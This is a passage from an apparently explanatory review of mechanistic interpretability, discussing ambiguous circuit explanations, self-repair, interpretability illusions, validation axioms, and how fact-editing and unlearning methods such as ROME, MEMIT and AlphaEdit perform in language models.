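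Which algorithm the network uses can matter to an engineer. Suppose she wants to turn XOR into OR, so that the output is also 1 when both inputs are 1. If the network computes XOR as "at least one input is 1, and not both", she can disable the part that detects "both". If it computes XOR as "only the first input is 1, or only the second is", it has no such part, and she would need a different edit. She knows where the circuit is, but she can't be sure which algorithm it uses.

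Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models might therefore be less ambiguous, since they use the same components for many tasks, but the study didn't test any. It also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

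The paper also considers the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is good enough for prediction and control. That is reasonable for an engineer as long as the rival explanations predict the same effects from her edit. To check, she can look for an input on which their predictions differ, make the edit on a copy of the model, and run that input.

### When later layers compensate

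Wang and colleagues found that when they switched off the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. They suspected that this was caused by dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, and named it the Hydra effect.

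Researchers gave a model 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's chosen answer. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers that use its output.

A later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss. For example, suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit for "Paris". After the researcher ablates it, a later attention layer might add 1.2 more than before and the MLP layers might subtract 0.9 less, so the logit falls by only 0.9.

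Self-repair can undo an engineer's deletion, and it can also hide the right component from her. The researchers think that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation, so a list ranked by the effect of ablation may put an important component too low. Measuring the direct effect as well would reveal many of these components, but not those that act mainly through others.

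The researchers ablated whole layers and didn't identify the heads responsible. They also didn't establish why a network would learn to repair damage that it never suffers in use. They tentatively suggest that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that can compensate.

### Components that do the same job

Redundancy doesn't require any component to change what it does. Two components may supply the same information all the time when either would be enough. In the next table, A and B each have the value 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, and the model combines them in one of three ways:

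OR: logit difference = 4 × min(1, A + B)

AND: logit difference = 4 × A × B

Adder: logit difference = 2A + 2B

| | OR | AND | Adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A ablated | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B ablated | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR column, a researcher who ablates one component at a time misses both A and B, although together they produce the whole behaviour. Attribution patching also misses both, because A + B is 2 and the gradient is zero above the limit of 1.

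When either of two components, A and B, can produce the full logit difference of 4 on its own, a greedy search such as ACDC keeps only the one it tests last. If that is B, the resulting circuit has a perfect faithfulness score of 4 / 4. But if an engineer deletes B from the full model, A keeps the logit difference at 4. The circuit is faithful and minimal but incomplete, because it omits A, which she would also have to delete to remove the behavior.

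Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three arrangements gates and use them to find more complete circuits. Their method runs two searches, one that breaks the behaviour on a clean prompt and one that restores it on a corrupted prompt. In the OR case, restoring A alone brings the whole behaviour back, so the restoring search finds connections that the breaking search misses. Connections found only by the breaking search belong to AND gates, those found only by the restoring search belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to adders.

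Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. On three tasks, the combined circuits varied less from run to run than ordinary circuits of the same size, and removing them damaged the behaviour more. But they were no more faithful, which Chen and colleagues admit makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. The sorting also depends on both searches keeping about the same number of connections. If one keeps many more, some adders will look like AND or OR gates.

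The type of gate determines how much an engineer has to change to stop the behaviour. She can disable any one input to an AND gate but must disable every input to an OR gate. Disabling one input to an adder only weakens the behaviour.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

So far, the danger has been missing a component that matters. Interventions on a direction in activation space can produce the opposite mistake, making a layer seem to hold information that the model doesn't get from it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, discovered how this happens. To patch along a direction v (a vector of length 1), a researcher changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

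patched activation = base + (source · v − base · v) × v

Take an MLP layer with two neurons. The first has an output weight of zero, so it can't affect anything later in the model. The second has an output weight of 1, and raising its value makes the model more likely to answer "Paris". The first neuron is 2 for prompts about the Eiffel Tower and 0 for prompts about the Colosseum, while the second is 0 for both. The layer therefore contributes nothing to either answer. Now the researcher patches from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt along v = (0.71, 0.71), which points equally along both neurons:

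| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum, patched along v | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colosseum, whole layer patched | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Patching along v pushes the model towards "Paris" by connecting two neurons that the model itself never connects. The first neuron differs between the prompts, and the second affects the output. The result makes v look like the place where the model stores the city, even though it isn't. Patching the whole layer has no effect, which reveals the problem.

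Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search, which learns a direction for a proposed variable. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names in the indirect-object task, but it was in an MLP layer that hardly contributes to Wang and colleagues' circuit. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions are likely to exist in any MLP layer between two components that pass information to each other. But the method also found a genuine direction for the same information in the residual stream, and the researchers confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism.

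*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defends the method. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the reply argues in part that an explanation found this way is still useful because it lets people predict and manipulate the model.

Whether that is enough depends on what the engineer plans to do. If she wants to add a vector while the model runs, any direction that reliably changes the answer may be enough, though she risks side effects from putting the layer into a state it never normally reaches. If she wants to retrain the weights that supply the city, she will pick the wrong layer by following the direction in the example. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along a single direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so such an edit can change the answer even in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

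### When the alignment does the computing

Distributed alignment search maps a network to an algorithm using only rotations of the network's activations, but the theory of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, unrestricted non-linear maps can align almost any network with any algorithm, so we would learn nothing about the network from a perfect score with such maps.

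A map can itself do the computation that a researcher attributes to the network. Suppose a network computes XOR by copying its two inputs into the hidden layer, so that h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and then computing the answer in the next layer. A researcher wrongly believes that the hidden layer has already computed the answer, S. She chooses a map that turns (h₁, h₂) into (S, h₂), where S = h₁ XOR h₂. The map is reversible, because h₁ = S XOR h₂.

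She takes the base input (0, 1), for which S is 1, and the source input (1, 1), for which S is 0. Swapping in the source's S gives (0, 1), and reversing the map turns this into hidden values of (1, 1). The rest of the network then outputs 0, as her explanation predicts. She would get a perfect score on every other pair too, but only because her map, rather than the hidden layer, computes XOR.

A linear map can't do this, since no single direction has one value for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a different value for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Researchers usually justify using only linear maps by assuming that networks represent features as directions. Without that or some other assumption about how networks encode information, an engineer can't use the score to find out what a layer computes. Linear maps can still mislead, as the linear direction in the previous example did.

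### Comparing methods and features

Researchers have often tested new methods on different tasks and with different metrics, so it is hard to tell whether one method improves on another. Mueller and colleagues built a shared benchmark, *MIB* (2025), with two tracks covering four tasks and five language models. One track scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding a given variable in a model's activations.

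Attribution methods and learned masks did best at finding circuits. Senthil Kumar reports that EAP-IG, which combines attribution patching with integrated gradients, was the strongest overall. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it is trained on examples of the variable it has to find, whereas an autoencoder is trained without information about the task. Still, the result casts doubt on whether training an autoencoder first helps an engineer who already knows which variable she wants.

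Sparse autoencoders can also learn different features each time they are trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the feature activations were more stable than a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. The researchers conclude that a set of features is one useful way to describe a model's activations, not a list of the features the model really uses.

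A feature that appears in only one autoencoder can still be useful, since an engineer can save that autoencoder and test the effects of changing the feature. The instability matters more when she wants to know whether the feature persists after fine-tuning. If she trains a new autoencoder on the fine-tuned model, she may not find the feature again, and its absence won't show that the model has changed.

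### Checking every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a stricter set of tests, which they call axioms. They treat both the network and its explanation as programs with the same number of steps. Because the network works with vectors and the explanation works with symbols, such as "true" or "7", a researcher also has to provide translations in both directions. She then runs four comparisons at every step i:

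| Axiom | What she runs | What it has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The explanation from the input to step i | The network's state after step i |
| Component equivalence | Step i of the explanation, starting from the network's previous state | The network's state after step i |
| Prefix replaceability | The explanation up to step i, then the rest of the network | The network's output |
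| Component replaceability | The network with only step i replaced | The network's output |

Each comparison may fail on at most a share ε of inputs, where ε is the error rate the researcher will accept. She tests a sample of inputs, counts the failures and calculates a confidence interval for the true error rate. If there are no failures on 1,000 inputs, for instance, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.4%. This result applies only to inputs like the ones she sampled, so the test makes explicit which inputs the explanation covers.

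Checking whole sequences as well as single steps matters because small errors accumulate. If each of an explanation's ten steps is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be right only 82% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues note that the evidence for a well-known explanation of a network that does modular addition comes from tests of its separate steps, which don't show whether errors accumulate across them. They also criticise the usual score for interchange interventions because it compares only outputs, not intermediate states.

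They applied the axioms to that network and to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. According to their explanation, the transformer first splits the formula into clauses and then tries different combinations of values for the variables. Both networks are tiny, and each does only one task. The method needs an explanation of the whole computation in discrete symbols, which nobody has for a large language model.

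Passing the four axioms would give an engineer much better evidence about function than a faithfulness score does, but the axioms don't limit how complicated the translations can be. The false explanation of the XOR network would pass all four without error, because the translation can compute XOR just as the map did. Palumbo and colleagues add two informal axioms as a goal for future work but don't use them in their analysis. Until researchers agree on a limit, the engineer has to judge for herself whether the translations are doing computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

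## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell an engineer where to edit it?

An explanation that fails the strictest tests may still show an engineer which weights to change. Editing facts is a convenient way to check this, because it is easy to specify what an edit should do. If an engineer edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should give that answer however the question is worded, and it should still place the Louvre in Paris.

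### Rewriting one fact with ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, based an editing method on a causal explanation of how the model recalls facts. They ran causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the model's answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the subject's last token ("Tower" in "Eiffel Tower"), recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. The researchers proposed that middle MLP layers respond to the subject by adding facts about it to the residual stream, and that later attention layers copy those facts to the end of the prompt.

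Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix W of one such MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the layer's output, Wk. An edit has three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject after 50 short random texts, and average the neurons' activations to get the key k*.
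2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model give the new answer but hardly changes how it completes "[subject] is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k* into v*.

The last step has an exact formula:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The added matrix has rank one. C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, and using it minimizes the disturbance to other stored values.

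A made-up layer with two neurons shows what C contributes. The first number in the layer's output counts towards "Paris" and the second towards "Rome". The key is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 1) for the Louvre, and W = [2 1; 0 1]. To make the model place the tower in Rome, the engineer sets v* = (0, 2), so v* − Wk* = (−2, 2). The two keys give C = [2 1; 1 1], so C⁻¹k* = (1, −1), and the denominator is 1. The update is the column (−2, 2) times the row (1, −1), which is [−2 2; 2 −2].

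| Weight matrix | Output for Eiffel Tower | Output for Louvre |
|---|---|---|
| Original, [2 1; 0 1] | (2, 0): Paris | (3, 1): Paris |
| Edited without C, [0 1; 2 1] | (0, 2): Rome | (1, 3): Rome |
| Edited with C, [0 3; 2 −1] | (0, 2): Rome | (3, 1): Paris |

Without C, the edit also changes the model's output for the Louvre's location. A real layer handles far more subjects than it has neurons, so ROME can limit this kind of damage but not rule it out.

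Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last shows how often it still gave the right answer the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| Method | Same prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
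|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on both paraphrases and similar subjects, but volunteers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from the limited fine-tuning.

The same group's next method, MEMIT, spreads the update over several layers and inserts many facts at once. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give the formula for one layer as

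update = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ and V₁ are the new facts' keys and values. K₀ holds keys for facts the model should keep, usually estimated from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. ROME fits its one new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones.

Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. It worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as evidence that they had correctly identified where the model stores facts.

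### Editing at other layers

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made it one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect, the share of the right answer's lost probability that returned when they restored a group of five neighbouring MLP layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, in separate edits, and scored each edit:

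rewrite score = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The score uses the probability of the false answer. For example, an edit that raises it from 2% to 90% scores 0.88 / 0.98, or about 90%.

For many facts, the tracing effect was largest outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. For some it peaked in layers 1 to 3, and for others in layers 16 to 20. Yet edits at layer 6 had an average rewrite score of 99%, and the average was above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

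If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should have been easier to change there. The correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from each kind of information:

| Information used | Share of variation predicted (R²) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
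| Layer edited | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

An engineer who already knows which layer she is editing therefore gains almost nothing from knowing the tracing effect.

ROME worked so well that these figures look a little more dramatic than they are. Average scores were above 96% at almost every layer, so most of the variation between layers probably comes from the last one, and there was little else for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held for paraphrases and similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when the researchers localized facts by setting activations to zero.

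### Why storage and editing can come apart

Restoring an activation shows where the model's own computation carries a fact. An edit succeeds if the new weights outweigh that computation, which may be possible from many places in the model because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

Suppose layer 6 adds 1 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", and layer 16 adds 6, for a total of 7. Tracing would point to layer 16. If an engineer edits layer 6 so that it adds −8 instead, the total becomes −2 and the model answers "Rome", although layer 16 still adds 6 in favour of "Paris". ROME is well suited to this kind of override because it chooses v* by its effect on the final answer, so v* can be made strong enough to outweigh the other layers.

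Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, citing evidence that transformers tolerate changes in the order of their layers. Hase and colleagues cite other evidence that rearranging layers badly damages a model, so they expect that where information enters the residual stream matters, but they leave the question open.

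They also think tracing had some use. It drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, but it didn't help with choosing the layer for a particular fact.

### Edits that resemble the tracing experiment

Perhaps tracing would help more with a different kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried five, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

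| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | What the edit tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Clean | Make a false answer, such as "Sweden", more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely |

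They made each kind of edit with ROME, with MEMIT, and with limited fine-tuning of one layer or five. Across these experiments, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation in scores on average. This left much more unexplained variation than in the first experiment, but tracing accounted for at most 3.2 additional percentage points.

Tracing helped most with fact forcing by fine-tuning, where it added about 3 points. Fact forcing has little practical use, and it closely matches the tracing experiment because both use a noisy subject and try to recover the right answer. Even here, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing result for each fact. Tracing also hardly helped with erasure, and this result matters more because knowing where a fact is stored would seem most useful for deleting it.

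The experiments covered only simple English facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later work on other models has had mixed results with tracing. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is was traced to layer 12, 16 or 20 of one model, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of these, LLaDA, tracing results correlated closely with the success of edits across layers (0.98). The correlation was much weaker in another, Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a much wider range of layers.

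In a version of Gemma 3 that handles images and text, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers. Tracing raised the success rate from 94.8% to 95.2%. It raised one of two generalization scores from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered one of two scores for preserving other knowledge from 19.8 to 17.4. The last three layers may also be a weak baseline, since the last layer was the only one where ROME did worse in GPT-J.

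Tracing can suggest that editing one place in a model isn't enough. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and descriptions of rules in GPT-J mainly to layers 2 to 4 and particular instances of those rules to layers 13 to 15, so its method edits both ranges.

Researchers still choose layers in different ways. *Moir* (2026) uses average tracing effects, and found that instruction tuning moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. An engineer therefore can't assume that a base model's best layers carry over to its chat version. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses an editing toolkit's default layer instead of tracing. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used tracing to pick layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, and also tried MEMIT on eight ranges of layers, with the same 1,000 facts each time. An engineer would do well to compare ranges this way, because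 it directly measures whether the edits succeed.

### Removing a fact for good

An edit that overrides a fact leaves the old one in the model. In the Paris example, layer 16 still favours "Paris", so a different kind of question or a little more training might bring the old answer back. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localization does help with lasting removal if it finds the right mechanism.

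Guo and colleagues criticise causal tracing and attribution patching for scoring components only by their effect on the output. These methods tend to pick components that extract a fact from the residual stream and turn it into an answer, and the model may have other ways to extract it. They looked instead for the MLP layers that look up the fact and add it to the residual stream.

Their main dataset listed the sports of 1,567 athletes. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two. For CounterFact, where the answers are too varied for probes, they used path patching to find the components that write the answer, and then the MLP layers that feed into those components.

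They then fine-tuned only the chosen components, with a loss that rewarded changing the target facts, keeping other facts and predicting ordinary text. Causal tracing, attribution patching, fact lookup and random selection all got the same number of trainable parameters. In one experiment, the aim was to make the models forget which athletes play basketball:

| Components trained | Still answers "basketball" | Right answer in multiple choice | Other facts kept | General knowledge (MMLU) |
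|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

When attribution patching is used to choose where to edit, the fact seems to be gone if the prompt is in its original form, but the model usually still answers a multiple-choice question about it correctly. Guessing among the four sports would be right 25% of the time.

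In another experiment, Guo and colleagues edited a model to give 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport, retrained it on the true sports of half of them, and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to fact lookup. This may be because edits guided by output effects left the true sport in the early layers, where probes could still read it almost perfectly.

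This is good evidence that one kind of localization beats another, but weaker evidence that fact lookup localization beats no localization. In the basketball experiment, training the whole model did nearly as well as training the lookup layers (19.6% against 11.0%). In the retraining test, the appendix describes the whole model, all MLP layers and even random components as competitive with fact lookup. When the task was to change every player of one sport to golf, most choices of components did about equally well. Fact lookup had its clearest advantage when the researchers changed individual athletes' sports, where it led by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport on multiple-choice questions.

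They didn't test the simpler rule of always training the same early MLP layers. The lookup layers for athletes are early MLP layers, close to the ones that Hase and colleagues would edit without looking at tracing results. If this rule worked as well, an engineer wouldn't need to analyse the lookup mechanism for each kind of fact.

The two studies are compatible because Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether the model gave a new answer, while Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old answer came back.

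### Consequences that don't follow from an edit

An edited model may not update related facts the way a person does when she learns that a landmark has moved. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This fits how ROME works, because the edit responds to the key for "Space Needle", and a prompt that begins with Seattle produces a different key.

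A successful edit can also lead the model to fabricate details that were not part of the edit. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

### Thousands of edits to the same model

An engineer who maintains a model will want to edit it again and again, and small side effects add up. AlphaEdit is an attempt to prevent this. Fang and colleagues allow only updates that have no effect on the keys the model should preserve:

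update × K₀ = 0

In the two-neuron example, if the Louvre is the only fact to preserve, each row of the update must be a multiple of (1, −1). A real layer has thousands of neurons and so many more directions to choose from, though text leaves few of them completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the preserved keys barely use it (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ of at most 0.01). If P is the matrix that projects onto the free directions, the solution is

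update = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which AlphaEdit is also designed to preserve, and the identity matrix I keeps the update small. The next table shows scores for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits, measured as before.

| Method | Same prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
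| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Since the score compares only two answers, choosing between them at random would give 50%. MEMIT scored much higher in GPT-J, at 98.6% on the same prompts. AlphaEdit has the best scores here, but its accuracy on similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which don't represent everything the model knows.

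Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained similar success rates after 2,000 edits and then continued editing. After 5,000 edits, the share of new answers the model preferred had fallen to 48% or 49% in all four models they tested. After 10,000, it had risen to 69% in Llama 3 8B and 98% in GPT-J, but the researchers can't say whether the recoveries are real. One possibility is that the free directions run out. Llama 3 8B also lost general abilities, with its MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000.

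How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's design. It worked well in Qwen2.5-3B but reached only 45% in Gemma-2-2B after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because Gemma 2 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, a step that AlphaEdit's formula leaves out.

Repeated edits can make the model harder to explain. *Circuit-Diff* edited only one fact per copy of the model, because a transcoder trained on the original model fit the edited model much worse as the number of edits grew. An engineer who wants to use attribution graphs after many edits may have to train a new transcoder.

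### Letting the edited model write its own answer

Most of these scores come from comparing probabilities, not from evaluating text the model writes. Suresh and Hariharan found that models with excellent scores after 2,000 edits produced incoherent text, though they couldn't rule out a software fault.

Other evaluations use teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words at every step. Suppose the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola", and the edited model begins with "Carlos". The tester replaces "Carlos" with "Horacio", and the model may then predict "Coppola" and get half marks. A real user would get an answer that names Carlos, because nobody would correct the first word. Testers also often cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so they don't see when a model gives the right name and then contradicts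 it.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this matters. They collected 19,249 questions from existing question sets and edited models to fix their wrong answers, one edit at a time. Then they let each model write freely and had another language model judge what it wrote. The table shows the usual score before each arrow and the score for free writing after it.

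| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% → 61% | 100% → 56% | 100% → 56% |
| ROME (refined version) | 96% → 59% | 85% → 56% | 99% → 69% |
| MEMIT | 93% → 55% | 85% → 56% | 97% → 65% |

Fine-tuning did about as well as ROME in two of the three models, and at least as well in all three when the researchers paraphrased the questions. On an older question set, zsRE, ROME clearly beat fine-tuning in every model, for example by 74% to 56% in Llama-2-7b-chat. So an editing method based on an explanation of the model sometimes beats fine-tuning, depending on the questions.

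The average success rate in free writing fell to about 10% after 1,000 consecutive edits across the methods Yang and colleagues tested. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses free writing as a main test, and reports that many methods score well under teacher forcing but much worse when the model continues from its own words. Orgad and colleagues list methods like ROME and AlphaEdit among the best-validated uses of interpretability, but they describe targeted fixes of this kind as "not yet fully practical".

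## Does it help to train only the parts that a circuit analysis picks out?

ROME and similar methods can calculate new weights because the engineer knows which answer she wants for a given subject. If she wants a model to get better at word problems, or to judge sentiment in a new language, she has no single answer to insert, so she has to train the model on examples. She can still use a causal explanation to choose which weights to train. In locate-then-update, she finds the components that matter for the target task, trains those and freezes the others.

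An ordinary training step moves every weight w a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Locate-then-update adds a mask:

new w = w − η × m × (gradient of the loss with respect to w)

Here η is the learning rate, and m is 1 for weights in the chosen components and 0 for all others. The loss often has two parts, so that the model learns the target task without losing the retained ones:

loss = (loss on the target task) + λ × (loss on the retained tasks)

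### Components that matter only after training

Circuit analysis finds the components that affect what a model does now, but the engineer needs the ones that will matter once the model has learned the task. A model with two weights shows how these can differ:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0

The training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the model outputs 1 for both. Patching the second component has no effect because its weight is zero, so a circuit analysis picks only the first. Whether that is the right choice depends on the target task:

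| Target task | Gradient for w₁ | Gradient for w₂ | Squared error after training only w₁ | Squared error after training only w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | −4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

In the first task, the model only has to do more of what it already does, and the analysis picks out the right weight to train. In the second, if the engineer followed the analysis, she would train the one weight that can't help and freeze the one she needs.

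Locate-then-update therefore relies on the premise that fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits the model already has. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren et al., 2025) bases its method on this premise and supports it by citing Jain et al. (2023), Prakash et al. (2024) and Chhabra et al. (2025). *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites the same three studies as evidence that mechanisms change drastically during fine-tuning. The two readings are partly compatible, since a circuit can become much stronger while staying in the same place, but they lead to opposite advice about what to freeze.

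The answer may depend on the task. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines two models that other researchers had retrained to fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It compares each model's 1,000 most influential connections before and after retraining, using only prompts that both versions answered correctly. The table gives the Jaccard index for those connections and the average layer where the influence lies, with Qwen2.5-7B first in each cell and LLaMA-2-7B second.

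| Task | Jaccard index | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.193, 0.088 | 17.5, 18.2 | 20.4, 19.8 |
| Comparing years | 0.290, 0.054 | 18.7, 17.3 | 14.4, 11.7 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 0.008, 0.032 | 16.5, 17.1 | 4.8, 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 0.225, 0.018 | 13.7, 13.1 | 3.8, 3.9 |

In the last two tasks, where the answer depends on the whole sequence, the influence moved to much earlier layers. Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves some mechanisms and reorganizes others. The overlap figures are weaker evidence for this than the layer results. Even for indirect objects, an index of 0.193 means that only about 324 of the 1,000 connections stayed on the list. Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the prompts also changes a circuit, so some of that turnover would appear without any training.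 Changing how a model generates text is also a much bigger change than most engineers want to make.

### Strengthening correct reasoning

Prakash and colleagues tried to improve four models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems made from 100 templates. A solution has many tokens, so the researchers first had to find where it goes wrong.

For each problem, they collected one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. One came from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, and the other from random sampling. They then looked for the pivotal token, the one that changes the outcome. If f gives the final answer the model reaches by continuing greedily, token yₖ of a wrong solution is pivotal when

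f(y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) is right and f(y₁, …, yₖ) is wrong

One problem concerns 67 pupils, 38 of them girls. The two solutions first differ after the word "girls", where one has a comma and the other a full stop. The full stop does not cause the error, because the model still reaches the right answer if it continues greedily from there. The researchers therefore gave the model longer and longer beginnings of the wrong solution. It still reached the right answer until the text got to "6 girls were absent, but no". The pivotal token is "no", and the model should have written "the" instead.

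The second stage looks for components that favour "the" over "no" at that point. Each query, key or value part of an attention head, and each MLP neuron, gets a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1:

new output = (1 + mᵢ) × (original output)

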